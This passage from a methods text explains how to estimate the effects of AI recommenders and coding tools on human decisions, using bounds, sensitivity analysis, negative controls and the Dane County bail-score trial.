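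A randomised pilot with about 50 agents also gave similar results, but it is a weaker check than randomisation would suggest. The researchers did not know which agents were in the control group, so they compared the agents chosen for the tool with everyone else who lacked it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, gives some support to the finding that the best agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. It also reports signs that such tools can disrupt the work of top performers.

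The 15% is an effect of access, since agents were free to ignore the suggestions. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, but they chose how closely to follow them, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between agents. Dividing the 15% by the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion would not give the effect of using one, because agents apparently learned something that also helped them in chats without advice. When the software failed, agents who had been using it remained more productive than they had been before they got it.

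He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied a tool whose effects changed much faster. They identified 806 open-source projects on GitHub that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The projects' developers chose whether and when to adopt it. The researchers matched these projects with 1,380 others that had a similar history of activity but no visible sign of Cursor.

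The researchers predicted how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, using only data from projects without it, including adopters before they started using it. They then subtracted this prediction from the actual outcome to estimate Cursor's effect. For all five outcomes, a test found no evidence that adopters were already diverging from other projects before adoption. The test excluded the month just before adoption because developers might have tried Cursor before adding the settings file used to date adoption.

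Adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the increase had disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, the increase was 29% (95% interval about 4% to 58%). Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. A study that stopped after one month would have found mostly the benefit, and the 29% average alone hides how briefly that benefit lasted.

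The predictions also used each project's size and number of contributors in the months after adoption. Cursor may have changed both, so adjusting for them could remove part of its effect. Developers on the comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the estimates describe adding Cursor to whatever people already used. A settings file shows that someone set up Cursor for the project, but not how many contributors used it or for how long. He and colleagues therefore interpret their main estimates as effects of adoption, averaged over heavy and light use.

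## What can be concluded when no clean comparison exists?

Some agencies have no experiment, no instrument and no records from before they introduced the recommender. They know only which decisions officers made with its advice and how many were right. In the invented agency, officers consulted it on half of the 2,000 applications and were right on 75% of those and 84% of the others. An analyst can't calculate the recommender's effect from these figures alone, but can work out which effects are possible.

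### Bounds without assumptions

The average effect over all cases is officers' accuracy with advice on every application minus their accuracy with advice on none. The agency has seen half of each:

- With advice on everything, officers would be right on the 750 consulted applications they already got right, and on anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of the rest. That is 37.5% to 87.5% of all applications.
- With no advice, they would be right on the 840 unconsulted applications they already got right, and on anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of the rest, or 42% to 92%.

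The average effect therefore lies between 37.5 − 92 = −54.5 points and 87.5 − 42 = +45.5 points. The effect on consulted cases lies between −25 and +75 points, because officers without advice might have got all of those applications right or none of them.

When a decision can only be right or wrong, these ranges are always 100 percentage points wide and include zero. More applications would not narrow them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls an effect partially identified when the data are compatible with more than one value. The statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful.

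### Adding one assumption at a time

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions gradually and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the agency, this might give:

| Assumption added | Effect on consulted cases |
|---|---|
| None | −25 to +75 points |
| Consulted applications would have gone no better unaided than the others | −9 to +75 |
| The same holds among applications with the same difficulty label | −4.2 to +75 |
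| Unaided officers would have been right on at least half of the consulted applications | −4.2 to +25 |

Under the first assumption, officers without advice would have been right on at most 84% of the consulted applications, so the effect is at least 75 − 84 = −9 points. The naive comparison is a poor estimate of the effect here, but under this assumption it is a valid lower bound. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes the opposite assumption, that people who choose a treatment would have done at least as well as others anyway.

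A lower bound of −9 points rules out only serious harm. The same assumption is more useful when officers' decisions to consult depend less on how hard the application is. If they consult on 40% of easy applications and 60% of hard ones, the naive comparison is +2 points. The assumption then implies that the advice helps by at least 2 points, apart from sampling error.

The assumption fails whenever the consulted cases would have gone better than the others even without advice. This can happen if officers use the tool mainly to confirm routine decisions, or if the best officers adopt it first. In the earlier example of a useless recommender, officers consulted mostly on retail applications, which were easier, and the naive comparison was +8. An analyst who took +8 as a lower bound on the tool's effect would wrongly conclude that it helps. Evidence that officers choose difficult cases isn't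 enough to justify the assumption, because differences in sector or skill could outweigh the effect of difficulty.

The third row uses the clerk's labels, 20% of which were wrong. Adjusting for these labels gave a misleading estimate of −4.2 points for consulted cases, but −4.2 is a correct lower bound and is tighter than −9. The last row assumes that unaided officers would do at least as well as a coin toss. This assumption could fail if some applications are deceptive.

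One could also assume that advice never turns a right decision into a wrong one. This raises the lower bound to zero, but only by assuming that the recommender does no harm, which is part of what the agency wants to find out.

The data can sometimes refute an assumption. Suppose the analyst assumes that officers skip the advice only where it would have turned a right decision into a wrong one. If that were true, they would have been right on every application they decided alone, but they were wrong on 160 of them.

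### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to account for an entire estimated effect. In the retail and construction example, suppose the analyst doesn't know which sector each application came from. Officers were right on 79% of consulted applications and 71% of the others. Sector accounts for the whole difference, so a good sensitivity analysis should show that a confounder like this could do so.

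Paul Rosenbaum's method compares pairs of similar cases. If the analyst randomly pairs each consulted application with an unconsulted one, there will be about 229 pairs in which officers are right only on the consulted application and about 149 in which they are right only on the other. If the tool were useless and there were no confounding, the split should be close to even. But if a hidden difference could give one application up to 1.3 times the odds of being consulted, and also determined which of the two was decided correctly, bias alone could put about 214 of these 378 pairs in the recommender's favour. The observed 229 would then no longer be statistically significant.

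The E-value, from Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, considers a confounder's links to both consulting and accuracy. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that, for a difference between two rates, the analyst first divides one rate by the other. Here R = 79 / 71 = 1.11, and

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.47.

A confounder could explain the whole gap if it were 1.47 times as common among consulted applications and made a right decision 1.47 times as likely. If one ratio is lower, the other must be higher.

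Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose a "robustness value" for regression estimates. It measures a confounder by the share of variation it explains in consulting and in accuracy, after the recorded characteristics have explained what they can. An analyst can calculate it from an ordinary regression table. Let f be the estimate divided by its standard error and then by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which here is 4.15 / √1,998 = 0.093. Then

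robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) = 8.9%.

A confounder that explains less than 8.9% of both can't reduce the estimate to zero.

| Measure | Needed to erase the result | Actual strength of sector |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbaum: ratio of the odds of consulting | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| E-value: ratios for consulting and for accuracy | 1.47 and 1.47 | 2.33 and 1.31 |
| Robustness value: variation explained in consulting and in accuracy | 8.9% and 8.9% | 16% and 4.5% |

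On the last two measures, sector's link with accuracy falls below the threshold, but sector still explains away the result because it is so strongly related to consulting. An analyst who checked only the link with accuracy would wrongly conclude that sector could not explain the result. The E-value also depends on whether the analyst counts right decisions or mistakes. Counting mistakes (21% and 29%) gives 2.11 for the same data.

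Cinelli and Hazlett point out that more data shrinks an estimate's standard error but doesn't make the estimate more robust to confounding. They also found that in three leading political science journals in 2017, only 4 of 64 papers that used a causal design other than a randomised experiment included a formal sensitivity analysis to test this robustness.

### Benchmarking against recorded confounders

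A robustness value of 8.9% is hard to interpret without some idea of how strong a real confounder might be. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the unrecorded confounder with a recorded one. In their example, a study of violence in Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of support for peace. The robustness value was 13.9%.

Gender was probably the visible characteristic that most affected whom attackers chose within a village, partly because militias targeted women for sexual violence. An unrecorded confounder as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury, and would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. A confounder three times as strong would reduce it to 32%, and the result might no longer be statistically significant. The argument is persuasive only to readers who accept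 that no unrecorded reason for injury could be much stronger than gender.

For an optional recommender, it is often hard to defend the claim that nothing unrecorded matters more than what was recorded. At the agency, the clerk's difficulty label explains about 13% of the variation in consulting. But officers judge difficulty for themselves, and true difficulty explains about 26% of the variation that remains after accounting for the label. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier measures of robustness can mislead when recorded characteristics are correlated with the missing one, as the label is with true difficulty.

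### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the recommender can't have had any effect, so any difference must come from bias or chance. Suppose an intake worker checks each application before an officer sees it, and is right on 95% of easy applications and 75% of hard ones. Intake workers would be right on 79% of the applications for which officers later consult the recommender and 91% of the others. The recommender's advice can't have caused this 12-point gap, because the intake check came first.

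The gap suggests that consulted applications were harder, which supports using −9 as a lower bound. But it understates the size of the bias, because difficulty lowers officers' accuracy by 30 points and intake workers' accuracy by only 20. Subtracting the gap of −12 from the naive comparison of −9 gives +3, while the true effect is +9.

Other negative controls replace the tool with something that should have no effect. Suppose the recommendation page occasionally fails to load, at random. Officers wanted advice on those applications but received none, and they are right on 66% of them. That is 18 points below their accuracy on applications where they never clicked, and the difference is the selection bias. With 100 failed clicks, this estimate would have a standard error of about 5 points.

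*The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* applies a similar idea to the question of whether shingles vaccination is related to dementia. The researchers calculated E-values and repeated the analysis with flu vaccination in place of shingles vaccination. People who get vaccinated may be more careful about their health, so a similar result for both vaccines would suggest confounding. It wouldn't prove confounding, because flu vaccination might also affect the risk of dementia.

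A negative control, or placebo test, that shows no difference is reassuring only if its confidence interval is narrow. Suppose an analyst estimates that a recommender raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, then runs a placebo test with 250 applications in each group and finds no difference. If accuracy is about 75%, the 95% interval runs from about −7.6 to +7.6 points, so bias could still account for the whole estimate. Ruling out a bias of more than 2 points would take about 3,600 applications in each group. The interval in PRAIM's placebo test was also too wide to rule out a substantial bias.

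A precise null result can still mislead if the control doesn't share the confounder. For example, officers may consult the recommender when a legal question puzzles them, while intake workers never look at legal questions. The intake comparison would then show no difference even though the comparison of officers' decisions was biased. Cinelli and Hazlett call null results on such tests "certainly not dispositive" for this reason.

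### When the decision hides the outcome

All the calculations so far assume that the agency can find out which decisions were right. The selective labels problem often prevents this. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so court records don't show whether detention was necessary.

The bail trial in Dane County, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), had this problem. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge saw risk scores for the even-numbered ones. Nobody else knew the next number, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into that group. Court staff gave the judge a printout with scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, a warning flag for violent crime, and a recommendation. The scores were based on criminal history and age but not race or gender.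 The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

Imai and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of the scores separately for defendants who would commit a crime only if released, those who would commit one whether or not they were released, and those who would not commit one either way. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to. The analysis needed an assumption about unrecorded information that might affect both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, so they added a sensitivity analysis. They found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. They also found signs, in preliminary data, that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky.

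Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid that assumption by asking only what each defendant would have done if released without a deposit. Imai and colleagues' counts, from a slightly earlier version of the data, show how the method works for new crimes:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
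| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The judge's error rate is unknown in both groups. Without the scores, at least 22.38% of decisions were wrong, because in those cases the judge released someone who went on to commit a crime. If every cash bail decision was also unnecessary, the error rate was about 48%.

The change in the error rate is easier to estimate than the rate itself. Because the county assigned the scores almost at random, the share of defendants who would commit no crime if released should be the same in both groups. The judge either releases these people, which the court can observe, or sets unnecessary bail, which it can't. If the first share rises by 0.67 points, the second must fall by 0.67 points. Therefore

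change in error rate = change in releases followed by a crime − change in releases followed by no crime

= −1.07 − 0.67 = −1.74 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' own non-significant estimate uses updated data and adjusts for recorded characteristics. Its standard error is about 3.6 points, so the trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. They calculate that a trial of 2,000 cases would detect a 5-point change only 30% of the time, and a trial of 5,000 cases would detect it 62% of the time. If the agency randomised the same number of applications and audited every decision, its standard error would be only about half as large.

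The method also depends on how it defines a right decision. Cash bail counts as right for anyone who would commit a crime if released, even someone who would also commit one after paying bail. A court that cares about preventing crime might not regard that decision as a success.

### Could the algorithm do better alone?

The algorithm never set bail by itself in the trial, but staff calculated its recommendation for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare these recommendations with the judge's decisions in the 943 cases where the judge did not see them:

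| | Algorithm recommends release | Algorithm recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements matter. In the 195 cases where the judge was more lenient, the court saw what happened after release. If the person committed no crime, the judge was right and the algorithm would have been wrong.

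In the other 89 cases, nobody knows what would have happened after release. The algorithm could have been right and the judge wrong in all 89, or the reverse. The difference between their error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range of 178 decisions, or about 19 percentage points. The cases with scores shown help narrow this range, because the judge overruled a recommendation to release in only 7.4% of them. Since the two groups should contain similar defendants, the range shrinks to about 15 points, and adjusting for recorded characteristics can narrow it further.

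Despite this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the algorithm alone would impose unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. They found no clear difference in how often each would release someone who went on to commit a crime. Which is better therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge was preferable if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. At lower ratios, they could not determine which was better. The algorithm was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried, from 1/100 to 100.

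This result applies to the county's rule for turning scores into recommendations. A rule that recommended cash bail less often might do better with the same scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found that it too would impose more unnecessary bail than the judge. They gave it only the information used to calculate the scores, so the test gives little evidence of how a newer model would do with the full case file.

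They also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the scores. Under the rule they found, the judge would see the scores only when both risk scores were fairly high and the warning flag for violence was on. This would lower the error rate by about 1 point compared with never showing the scores, an improvement too small to matter much in practice.

### Using the method without an experiment

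Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can also use observational data, but it then needs assumptions that the Dane County trial largely met by design. Whether the decision-maker sees the advice must satisfy the two conditions for ordinary adjustment, overlap and no unrecorded confounder. Advice in one case must not affect other cases, and it must affect the outcome only through the decision. This last assumption could fail if a judge told defendants their risk scores, because knowing the score might change how they behave.

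The analyst also needs a recommendation for every case, including those where nobody saw it. When people choose whether to consult the recommender, the records must capture every reason for consulting that is also related to the decision or the outcome. The method does not require the records to contain every reason for the judge's decision.

If they don't, the method can make the bias worse. Suppose a judge releases 75% of defendants, whatever their risk and with or without advice, but consults the scores mainly for riskier people. Among the defendants whose scores the judge consults, 60% would commit no crime if released, compared with 80% of the others.

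| Share of defendants | Consulted | Not consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 30% | 15% |
| Released, no new crime | 45% | 60% |
| Unnecessary bail (unobserved) | 15% | 20% |
| True error rate | 45% | 35% |

The advice has no effect, and the true error rates differ by 10 points only because of selection. The formula gives (30 − 15) − (45 − 60) = +30 points, three times the true difference. It wrongly assumes that both groups contain the same share of people who would commit no crime.

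A randomised offer would avoid this problem. The court could make the scores available in a random half of cases, then use the formula to compare all the cases in each half, whether or not the judge looked at the scores. The result would be the effect of offering the scores.

Researchers can compare an algorithm's decisions with human decisions even if nobody saw its advice, but without an experiment the bounds on the difference can be very wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison using records of 3,521 offenders in Pennsylvania, whose judges had no access to the algorithm. In 27% of cases, the algorithm predicted no new arrest but the judge imposed a prison sentence. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved without prison, so before any adjustment for recorded characteristics, the bounds on the difference in error rates are about 53 percentage points apart. All the bounds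 they calculated included zero, so they could not tell whether the judges or the algorithm made fewer mistakes.
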